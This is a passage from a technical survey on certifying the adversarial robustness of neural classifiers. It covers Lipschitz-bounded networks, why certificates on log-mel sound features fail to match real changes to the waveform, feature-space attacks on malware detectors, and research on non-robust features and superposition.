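The theorem's conditions limit its practical relevance. If we ignore C, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units needs about 32,000 examples before the theorem applies. With ten hidden layers of 100 units, the number is about 10^30, far more than any real data set contains. The task is also artificial, with stripes that become arbitrarily thin. Even the stable network is guaranteed to be stable only within a tiny radius, which is about 10^−20 for 10,000 training examples, at most as many test examples, and p = 0.1, again ignoring C. The theorem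 does not show that spoken keywords share this task's structure, though a network could well learn a similar giveaway from real recordings.

A second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues concerns whether an algorithm can find a network that is known to exist. The algorithm can read the training data to any finite precision, but never exactly. For any such algorithm, even a randomised one, there are training sets for which a network with nearly the lowest possible training error exists, but the algorithm can't compute that network's outputs with a success probability above 1/2. This is also a worst-case result, and it concerns fitting the training data, not stability.

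Liu and Hansen prove in a companion paper that stable networks exist much more generally. Suppose the set of inputs is closed and bounded, as it is for waveforms with samples between −1 and 1. For any correct labelling and any ε above zero, some network gives the right label at every input more than ε from the boundary between labels. The network can have either one hidden layer of unlimited width, or unlimited depth and a width of d + q + 2, where q is the number of labels. For the keyword recogniser, that width is 16,014.

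The two papers don't conflict, because Liu and Hansen let the network grow as much as necessary. They prove that a suitable network exists but don't show how to compute it.

### Building the limit into the network

A designer only needs a method that works for the network they plan to use, so they can choose a network whose Lipschitz constant is known from the start. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

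The Lipschitz bounds of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give the whole network a bound of about 3,300. But if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however many layers it has. A linear layer meets this condition if its matrix doesn't lengthen any vector. ReLU always meets it because it never moves two numbers further apart.

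When the input to such a network moves by a distance r, the whole list of scores moves by at most r. For the label to change, a rival score must first equal the winning score. The smallest change that makes them equal moves each by half the margin m between them, which moves the list of scores by m/√2. No input change smaller than m/√2 can therefore alter the label. With a margin of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.42. The earlier bound, m/(2L), would give only 0.3 because it limits each score separately.

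One run of the network both classifies a recording and provides its certificate. The Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs, so a new recording needs no further analysis of the network. Murray reports that this kind of check takes milliseconds per input.

With two classes, the restriction doesn't have to reduce accuracy in principle. Any classifier can be expressed as a score equal to the input's distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The labels stay the same, the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certificate is exactly the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any such score on a closed and bounded set. Each layer in these networks adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They know of no such result for networks with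 several scores.

One way to enforce the limit is to add a penalty during training, which pushes the matrices towards the right form but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. Another is to compute each matrix from freely adjustable numbers, using a formula whose result never lengthens a vector. LipNeXt, a network that Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, instead starts with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and adjusts them by small rotations. The training program calculates these rotations approximately, so it corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data.

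LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features one position sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

### Training for larger certificates

A small Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself, because the margins may be tiny. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small colour image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduces the margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

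Designers therefore train networks for large margins as well as correct answers. One common method penalises the network whenever the correct class's score leads by less than √2 · ε, where ε is the desired radius, so a radius of 0.14 requires a lead of about 0.2. Another method adds an extra class that means "no certificate" and sets its score to the runner-up's score plus √2 · ε. If the correct class scores higher than this extra class, the input is both correctly classified and certified, so ordinary training can improve accuracy and certification together.

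The table shows LipNeXt's ordinary and certified accuracy. The two ImageNet rows are separate networks, trained for different radii.

| Images | Weights | Correct | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% | – |
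| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, training for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14 lowers ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Even the more accurate network classifies only 57% of the images correctly, below the 71% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reached with smoothing at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, an older network called AOL certifies 49.0% of images at radius 0.42, more than the LipNeXt network in the first row, but classifies only 71.6% correctly.

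Larger networks have reduced the loss of accuracy. At radius 1, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network with 51 million weights classified 18.8% of the ImageNet images correctly and certified 14.2%. More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

The approach also excludes transformers that use standard attention layers. These layers multiply parts of the input together, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks.

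LipNeXt saves time by training with 16-bit numbers, but Brau and colleagues warn that, because of rounding, its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process. They also point out that a common way of estimating a matrix's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early overstates the certified robustness.

The theorem about fixed sizes still applies to networks with a small Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network with a constant of at most 1 could use the giveaway in the striped task. Two points only δ apart would then have different labels, so neither could have a certificate larger than δ. The network would be just as fragile, but its small certificates would reveal this.

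If the keyword recogniser's restricted layers start at the waveform, the certified radius is a distance between waveforms. If they start at the log-mel features, the radius is a distance between grids of band energies, and someone still has to work out which changes in the sound stay within it.

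## Why do changes to sound features not match changes in sound?

Robustness is easier to certify on log-mel features, which are arrays of band energies, than on waveforms, because the features contain fewer numbers and the verifier can skip the formula that computes them. But some of these arrays do not correspond to any sound, and an everyday change such as turning up the volume can change the array by much more than the proof covers.

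### From one second of sound to an array

The recording starts as a list of 16,000 samples between −1 and 1. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many ways to turn such a list into features. With the keyword recogniser's settings, the usual method works like this.

1. Cut the recording into frames of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), each starting 160 samples (10 milliseconds) after the previous one. One second gives 98 frames. Multiply each frame by a window, a curve that falls to about zero at both ends, so that the cut edges don't add false frequencies.
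2. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits each frame into 201 pure tones, 40 Hz apart, from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Each tone has a size and a phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). Square the size to get the tone's power, and discard the phase.
3. Add up the power in 64 overlapping bands with triangular filters, which give the most weight to the centre of each band. The centres are evenly spaced on the mel scale, 2595·log₁₀(1 + f/700), which roughly follows human hearing. If the filters cover the whole range, neighbouring centres are about 28 Hz apart at the bottom and 330 Hz apart at the top.
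4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.

The last step needs a small constant ε, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the standard form, log(energy + ε).

The result is a 64 by 98 array of 6,272 numbers. A convolutional network processes this array much as it would an image, but McLoughlin and colleagues warn that spectrograms are not pictures. A cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves up or to the side. Moving a pattern sideways in a spectrogram only makes the sound earlier or later, but moving it up or down can make it a completely different sound.

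Many of the settings are conventions. In *VGGish model released* (2017), Ellis explains that VGGish, a sound classifier from Google, took its frame length and step from speech recognition. The team used 64 bands because 64 was a convenient power of two, and chose the one-second input "somewhat arbitrarily". Newer systems still use 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds, but their number of bands differs. The audio model in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses 128. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper uses 80, according to Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization*.

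### What a proof about features covers

As before, ψ is the feature map and h is the network that turns features into a label. Suppose a verifier proves that h gives the same label to every array in a feature ball B around ψ(x). Let T be a set of real changes to the recording, such as every volume between half and double the original. The proof covers T if

ψ(x′) lies in B for every x′ in T.

If every recording in T has features inside B, they all get the same label, and the certificate is as good as one about waveforms. The proof does not determine the label of any recording in T whose features are outside B.

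B may also contain arrays that no recording produces, and these can make a proof fail. If the label changes only at such arrays, the verifier will return one of them as a counterexample. A successful proof is still correct for real sounds, because a label that is constant on all of B is also constant on the arrays in B that real sounds can produce.

A small feature ball can also contain very large changes to the waveform. For example, multiplying every sample by −1 turns the waveform upside down. If a typical sample has magnitude 0.1, this moves a one-second recording by a Euclidean distance of about 25. The features stay exactly the same because only the phase changes. The recording also sounds the same.

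### Arrays that no sound produces

Neighbouring frames share 240 of their 400 samples, so their spectra can't vary independently. The two frames on either side of a given frame together contain all its samples. If those two frames contain only zeros, the one between them does too. No waveform can therefore produce spectra with energy in the middle frame alone.

Such cases are common because the features contain more numbers than the waveform has samples. Before the phase is discarded, each frame's Fourier transform contains 400 independent real numbers, as many as the frame has samples. The 98 frames give 39,200 numbers, but these come from only 16,000 samples. Since the transform is linear, the arrays that come from waveforms form a flat slice of at most 16,000 dimensions in a space of 39,200, like a sheet of paper in a room. Almost every small change to the 39,200 numbers therefore gives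 an array that no waveform produces. Keeping only the power leaves 201 numbers per frame, or 19,698 in total, which is still more than 16,000.

The argument is weaker after the mel filters. The array then has only 6,272 numbers, so counting alone no longer rules out that every small change has a matching waveform. The audio compression method in *UniSRCodec* (2026) turns 65,536 samples into a mel array with a quarter as many numbers. The paper reports that programs called vocoders can accurately recover the missing phase from mel arrays alone.

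Mel arrays still have to obey some rules. With the settings above, the three lowest filters depend on only two power values, those at 40 and 80 Hz. Working out the filter weights gives

E₂ = 0.75·E₁ + 0.27·E₃

for the lowest three band energies (before adding ε) in every frame of every recording. A feature ball lets the three vary separately, so almost all the arrays in it break this rule. A finer Fourier transform or a higher starting frequency can remove the rule, and Ellis warns against making mel bands too narrow for a related reason.

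Whisper's features have a different limit, which is a floor 80 decibels below the loudest value. As Ahadzi and colleagues describe, Whisper pads every recording with zeros to 30 seconds, which gives 3,000 frames. It raises any value below the floor to the floor, then rescales the array so that 80 decibels correspond to 2 units. A one-second word fills about 100 frames, so the other 2,900 contain 232,000 values that are all exactly 2 below the peak. A feature ball includes arrays in which every one of these values is lower relative to the peak, which no recording can produce.

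An attacker can still get a real sound from an array that isn't the spectrogram of any sound. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) attacked spectrograms of music clips and converted them back to audio using the original phase. They then gave the audio to a second network, which classifies waveforms by genre. It was right for 78% of clips converted without an attack, but only 28% of those converted after one. The converted audio generally has a different spectrogram from the attacked one, yet enough of the change survived to fool the second network. The researchers didn't test mel spectrograms this way because converting even unaltered ones produced very noisy audio.

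### Real changes that leave the ball

Doubling every sample multiplies each band energy by four. If ε is negligible, this adds ln 4, about 1.39, to every log-mel value. The Euclidean distance between the original and new features is 1.39 · √6,272, or about 110, although listeners hear the same word, only louder.

A ball that covers this change has to be large. If the limit applies to each value separately, it must let all 6,272 values rise or fall by 1.39 independently. The ball then includes arrays where some bands have four times the energy and others a quarter, which could make one vowel resemble another. The volume changes lie on a single line through the ball, because one number describes each of them, so the proof could fail on other arrays in the ball even if the network handles every volume correctly.

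The same change in volume changes the features by different amounts in different models. Whisper takes the logarithm to base 10 and divides by 4, so doubling the amplitude adds 0.15 to a feature value. *MetaPerch* (2026), a model for animal sounds, uses the size of each tone instead of its power and multiplies the logarithm by 0.1. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the amplitude adds 0.07. A per-value radius of 0.1 would cover a doubling for MetaPerch but not for Whisper, so a feature radius can't be interpreted without knowing how the features are calculated.

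Very quiet changes can move the array even further. Suppose part of a recording is silent and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, Whisper's floor. If each sample then moves up or down at random by one step on a 16-bit scale, about 0.00003, the average energy in a band that covers a single tone rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and its logarithm rises by 7.2. This noise is practically inaudible, but it shifts the feature five times as far as doubling the amplitude of a spoken word.

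A short sound can also change features far away in time. Whisper's minimum feature value depends on the loudest value in the recording, so a single click with 100 times the previous peak energy raises the minimum by 0.5. All the padded values rise with it, even in frames nearly half a minute after the click.

A delay of just 10 milliseconds moves the whole array one column to the right. A band's energy might rise a thousandfold from one frame to the next at the start of a word. The delay then changes the value at that position by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, although listeners would still hear the same word.

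Engineers can choose features that reduce the effect of some of these changes. Ahadzi and colleagues replace Whisper's features with a version that uses per-channel energy normalization (PCEN), which divides each band's energy by a power of its recent average and then compresses the result. The exponent starts at 0.98, and training can adjust it. At the starting value, if all energies quadruple, then once the average has also quadrupled, the quotient is multiplied by 4^0.02, an increase of less than 3%.

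The complete new front end reduced the share of wrong words in children's speech from 13.2% to 11.1%. It was not designed for proofs, but a volume change that barely moves the features could fit inside a much smaller ball. PCEN does nothing about delays, though, and faint noise can still have a large effect after silence because the recent average is then so small.

### A noise classifier with two features

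Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, proved results about features. Their network distinguishes white, pink and brown noise, which differ in how quickly energy falls as frequency rises. The recordings are synthetic and last half a second. At each time step, the network receives only two numbers, the centroid and the slope of the mel spectrum. In MathWorks' *Classify Sound Using Deep Learning*, an example with the same data and features, each recording of 22,050 samples becomes 42 pairs of these numbers.

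The network classified every test recording correctly. Pal and Johnson then let the features vary by 50% to 90% of their mean, either at one time step or at all of them. The table shows the share of 300 recordings for which the software reported a proof.

| Allowed change | One time step | All time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the mean | 98.0% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 96.0% | 71.7% |
| 70% | 94.0% | 25.7% |
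| 80% | 85.3% | 12.3% |
| 90% | 63.3% | 8.3% |

The shares were the same whether one feature varied or both did. Pal and Johnson suggest that the first feature probably matters most to the classification.

They don't work out which sounds these changes describe, but the definitions of the features provide a partial answer. MathWorks defines the centroid as the average frequency, weighted by energy. The slope is the gradient of the straight line that best fits the spectrum, as Timbre and Orchestration's *Spectral Envelope* explains. Both come from the same band energies, so they are linked. Let f̄ be the plain average of the band frequencies, V the sum of their squared distances from f̄, and S the total energy. Then

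centroid = f̄ + slope · V / S.

For example, take three bands at 1, 2 and 3 kHz with energies 3, 2 and 1. The slope is −1 per kHz, f̄ is 2, V is 2 and S is 6, so the centroid is 2 − 2/6, or 1.67 kHz. Changing the centroid by up to 50% allows any value from 0.83 to 2.5 kHz. But a sound with the same slope must have a centroid of at least 1 kHz, because that is the lowest band, and below 2 kHz, because the slope is negative. No sound with this slope has a centroid in the rest of the range. If the energy is the same in every band, the slope is zero and the centroid must equal f̄, so changing the centroid alone always gives features that no sound has.

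When both features can vary, more of the changes correspond to real sounds, but some of those sounds should get a different label. Lowering the centroid of white noise and tilting its spectrum downwards turns it into pink noise, so a large enough range around a white noise recording would include the features of actual pink noise. The network should change its answer within that range, so the lack of a robustness certificate there is not a fault.

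Most volume changes fall outside the tested ranges. Changing the volume doesn't affect the centroid, which is a ratio, but it scales the slope in proportion to the energy. If the spectrum measures power, doubling the amplitude quadruples the slope, a change of 300%. Halving the amplitude lowers the slope by 75%, which is within the 80% range but not the 70% one. A test that lets only the centroid vary covers no volume changes unless the slope is zero.

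The proofs themselves are also open to doubt. The method represents the possible values inside the network as convex sets and assumes that multiplying two such sets entry by entry gives another convex set, which is not true in general. For example, if both sets consist of the pairs (a, 1 − a) for a between 0 and 1, the products include (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so they do not form a convex set. The reported shares are reliable only if the software accounts for this.

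The results for a second data set, of spoken vowels with twelve features per time step, are also puzzling. When one feature could vary by 50% at every step, 68.2% of the recordings received a certificate. When all twelve could vary, the share rose to 74.9%. It should have fallen or stayed the same, since a proof for changes to all twelve features also covers changes to just one. One possible explanation is that the 50% was relative to different averages in the two experiments.

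Pal and Johnson acknowledge that real systems face background noise, interference and distortion, while their own tests covered only limits on the size of each feature change. They call for further research to connect their measurements to practical problems.

### Measured effects of volume, filters and rooms

Other researchers start with a real change to the sound and measure how far the features move. Most of these studies use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by the inner layers of a trained network.

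Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, tested two embedding models, YAMNet and OpenL3, on city sounds. They raised the volume by 3 to 30 decibels, added reverberation, and removed high or low frequencies. Filtering moved the embeddings more than volume or reverberation did, which Srivastava and colleagues think is because filtering removes more of the information in the sound. A 30-decibel increase adds 6.9 to every log-mel value if nothing clips, so the size of a change in the input features is a poor guide to its effect deeper in the network.

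How distance is measured also matters. YAMNet was the more sensitive model when judged by how far individual recordings moved, but the overall distribution of embeddings shifted more for OpenL3 on one of the two data sets. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, yet a feature ball uses only one.

*Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on short music clips and found, for each clip, a direction in which the embedding moved steadily as an effect became stronger. These directions differed between clips and together covered many dimensions. If each effect moved all embeddings in the same direction, a proof could allow for that direction and keep the rest of the ball small. Removing the estimated directions from the embeddings did not generally make an instrument classifier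 more robust.

There is also no single radius that suits every model. *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (2026) compares how far embeddings move when the sound source changes and when the room changes. The source had the larger effect in nearly all models, but the size of the shifts varied widely, and some of the best models had much smaller shifts than some weaker ones. A radius that covers a change of room for one model may therefore be far too small for another.

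### The same problem in malware detection

The same mismatch occurs with other kinds of data. A malware detector for Android might turn each app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a feature map usually has no inverse, because different apps can have the same features and some lists of features belong to no app. The difficulty of finding a real object that matches a changed list of features is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

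An attacker can't edit the list of features freely, because the modified app must still work, stay malicious, look plausible and survive any preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code. Code that adds one feature the attacker wants may bring others with it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A real modification can therefore change many features at once and fall outside a small ball in feature space, much as a volume change does. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which copies code from other apps, evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, and took a few minutes per app on average.

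Sound is easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker with the weights can search among waveforms directly and never has to invert an array. Pierazzi and colleagues note that if a feature map is differentiable, an attacker can work backwards from the features to find out how to change the original object. The log-mel formula is differentiable as long as ε is added to the energy.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* uses histograms as inputs, which have the same problem as spectra. When the number of measurements is fixed, one bin's count can't rise unless another's falls. A proof over a feature ball also covers histograms that break this rule, unless the rule is added as a constraint.

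Whether the mismatch matters in practice seems to depend on the task. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained classifiers on changed inputs that need not correspond to anything real, then attacked them with realistic changes. The training gave effective protection when the task was detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) from their traffic. It helped only a little for text and did not help for malware. Using more unrealistic examples didn't close the gap.

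The study found that training on unrealistic examples helped when they moved the features in similar directions to the real attacks, and about as far. In the malware case, the directions were different and the changes much smaller. The study did not look at proofs, but comparing the directions and sizes of the changes would also be useful before relying on a feature ball. This can be slow because it requires realistic examples. In the malware experiments, an attack that modified working programs took 45 seconds per example, while a standard feature attack took 0.002 seconds.

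### Converting a feature radius into a waveform radius

A proof about features can still apply to waveforms if the feature map has a known Lipschitz constant K, which means that the features move at most K times as far as the waveform. If the proof covers a feature ball of radius r, every waveform closer than r/K to the original has features inside that ball. With r = 0.5 and K = 10, the certificate holds for all waveform changes smaller than 0.05. The impossible arrays in the ball don't invalidate the certificate, because the ball still contains the features of every real waveform in this range.

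Log-mel features are a poor choice for proving robustness. Doubling the amplitude of a band adds 1.39 to its log energy, whether the amplitude rises from 0.5 to 1 or from 0.000001 to 0.000002. A quieter band therefore needs a smaller change to the waveform to produce the same shift. Without ε, that change can be arbitrarily small, so no finite K exists.

Adding ε makes K finite, but K can still be very large. If a is the amplitude of a band (the square root of its energy), the feature is ln(a² + ε). Its slope is steepest at a = √ε, where it equals 1/√ε, or 100,000 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰. The Fourier transform magnifies changes to the waveform by roughly another factor of ten, so K is about a million. A per-value feature radius of 1 would then guarantee a waveform radius of about 0.000001. Changing a single sample by one 16-bit step moves the waveform about thirty times that far.

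A larger ε raises the guaranteed waveform radius. With ε = 0.001, K is at most about 450, so the same feature radius guarantees a waveform radius of at least 0.002. But noise with a typical sample magnitude well below 0.003 then almost disappears from the features.

One can also calculate a separate bound for each recording. With 400-sample frames, a waveform change of length d changes the amplitude of any band by at most about 14·d. A log energy stays within 0.1 of its original value if this change is below 4.9% of the band's amplitude. For a fairly loud band with amplitude 1.2, d can be as large as 0.004. For a band 60 decibels quieter, d can be only 0.000004, if ε is too small to matter. The quietest band in the quietest frame determines the radius for the whole recording, even if the network does not use that band.

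Scattering transforms avoid the problem. They resemble convolutional networks, but people design the filters instead of training them. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) explains that these transforms have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each layer separates its input into a smoothed part, which becomes features, and several frequency bands, whose absolute values go to the next layer. The filters' squared responses add up to at most 1 at every frequency.

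This gives K = 1 because the features of two waveforms are never further apart than the waveforms themselves. If the waveforms are a distance d apart, the first layer separates them into parts, and the squared distances between matching parts add up to at most d². Taking absolute values can't move two numbers further apart. Any portion of d² that goes into the first layer's features is not passed to later layers, and the same is true at each layer after that. The squared distances between all the features therefore add up to at most d².

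A feature radius of 0.02 is then also a waveform radius of 0.02. If the network that takes these features also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, a margin of 0.6 certifies a waveform radius of 0.42, just as it would without a feature map. Zou and colleagues also extend their method to ordinary convolutional networks, but the bounds are much looser. For the image classifier AlexNet, the bound was about 1,000 times the largest value they found numerically.

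Knowing K is not enough to extend a proof about small waveform changes to volume changes. Doubling the amplitude doubles every scattering feature, because the filters are linear and absolute values scale with their input. For a one-second recording with a typical sample magnitude of 0.1, this doubling moves the waveform by 12.6, which is 30 times the certified radius of 0.42. Taking the logarithm of the features would turn the doubling into a constant shift, but it would also bring back the problem near silence. A proof that covers ordinary volume changes usually has to start from the waveform and describe those changes directly.

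## Are learned features properties of the world or products of training?

Someone who doubts proofs about band energies may doubt proofs about learned features even more, because nobody decided what those should measure.

### How a filter becomes a feature

A convolutional filter in the keyword recogniser might have nine weights, which it applies to the log energies of three neighbouring bands in three successive frames. If the weights are −1 for the earliest frame, 0 for the middle one and 1 for the latest, the output is large wherever the energy rises quickly, as it does at the start of a word.

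The weights begin as random numbers. Training runs the network on labelled recordings and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are. It then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, one filter may respond to the starts of words and another to a pattern that nobody would have thought to measure.

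*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) uses a simplified loss to show how training weights features. Let y be 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. The usefulness of f, written ρ, is the average of y·f(x) over the data. If the classifier gives f the weight w, f contributes −w·ρ to the loss, so raising w lowers the loss at the rate ρ, regardless of the feature's other properties. If most recordings of "left" come from a room with a faint electrical hum, the hum might have ρ = 0.8 and the vowel ρ = 0.6. Training then increases the hum's weight faster than the vowel's.

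A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered data but not under attack. Suppose f is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with a weight vector of Euclidean length s. If the attacker can make changes of length up to ε, the worst change lowers y·f(x) by ε·s, so the feature's usefulness falls from ρ to ρ − ε·s. With ρ = 0.8 and s = 3, usefulness is 0.5 when ε = 0.1 but −0.7 when ε = 0.5, which means the feature points to the wrong label on average. The same feature can therefore be robust for one perturbation set and non-robust for another.

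### What "artificial" might mean

An artificial feature may be one without a name, such as a filter that responds when two bands rise while a third falls. But some learned features match categories that people use, even when the model was trained without labels. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) examined a general-purpose audio model trained this way and found units that respond to specific classes of sound. Some units responded to related attributes of speech or to musical pitch, and the units affected how well the model classified sounds.

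"Artificial" may also mean that the feature has no physical counterpart. Every learned feature is a fixed function of the waveform, so it has a definite value for each recording, just as loudness does. But that value may not correspond to any single physical cause, such as a movement of the tongue.

A more serious complaint is that the feature has no stable relation to what the network classifies. The hum stops predicting "left" when someone records in a different room. Engineers can check for this with new recordings, but a robustness proof doesn't cover it. A network that relies on the hum may give every input in the perturbation set the same label and still misclassify recordings from another room.

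### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether features that people can't see help to classify ordinary photographs. For each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, they chose a new label at random and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. To a person, the labels in the resulting training set look random.

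A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so everything people recognise in the pictures would lead the network to the wrong answer. Training on this version still gave 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies for the two experiments were 87.9% and 64.4%.

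The wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the new network was partly copying the old one. But the useful information could only be in the small alterations, and what the new network learned from them worked on unaltered photographs. The patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs too.

Non-robust features may also be more familiar to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. The paper tests this by training networks on the wrongly labelled images and evaluating them on images rebuilt to contain only the features of a robust network. The networks did better than chance, which suggests that the non-robust features are related to the robust ones.

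With random labels, the networks scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on the nine-class ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. With consistently wrong labels, which rule out any help from robust features that leaked into the training set, they scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is good evidence that the two kinds of feature overlap, but the CIFAR-10 result in the stricter, wrong-label test is only slightly above chance.

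### How much depends on the training method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that a single training method is too narrow a test of usefulness. They built one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved on ordinary images.

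On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy under every training method, while the non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst one. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular kind of training.

Another difficulty is that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these adversarial bugs. To find them, the researchers trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial image also shifted the copies' average output. If it barely did, the weakness was probably specific to the original network's weights.

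Bugs were common only among small changes. About 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the copies when each number in a CIFAR-10 image could change by up to 3 steps out of 255. At 8 steps, the share was 0.2%. Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately made adversarial images that didn't fool the copies, slight rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of them, while ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

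The same study repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the training image. If that network has learned to withstand attacks, the new images should mostly contain robust features. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained on different images.

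| Training | No attack | 3 steps out of 255 | 8 steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, with attacks during training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing the images made a network much more robust to the small attack, even though its training included no attacks, but it failed almost completely against the larger one. Crawford and colleagues found that the network was using non-robust features again, although the images came from a robust network. They conclude that the features depend on both the data set and how a network processes the input to solve the task.

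### Features that share space

Recent work gives one reason the network matters as well as the data. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others, so that raising any one of them by 1 raises the target by 0.05. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many features at once, so the overlap usually does little harm.

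In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task where they could compute the correct label after any change. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the attacks closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps.

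The data influenced how the features overlapped. When networks had to represent seven classes in two dimensions and the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred. Transformers trained on four collections of real images also developed similar overlaps from different starting weights, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust or brittle depending on which others it overlaps with. They show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim it is the only cause.

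*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that training on attacked inputs reduces superposition in small artificial networks, and found indirect signs of the same effect in an image classifier. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to explain this reduction by planting 30 strong features and 70 weak ones in artificial data. Training on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept every feature at two of those levels.

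The setup almost guarantees this result. The weak features never exceed 0.2, while the formula for the attack's size gives a length of about 1, so an attack can overwhelm any of them. Still, the experiment shows that the attacks used in training can affect whether a network keeps a feature that is present in the data.

### Sounds that match only inside the network

A learned feature can also be unaffected by differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such differences by constructing model metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen layer. For sound, they started with white noise and repeatedly adjusted the waveform until the layer's activations matched those for a recording of speech.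 Once the activations match at one layer, they also match at all later layers, so the network classifies both sounds as the same word.

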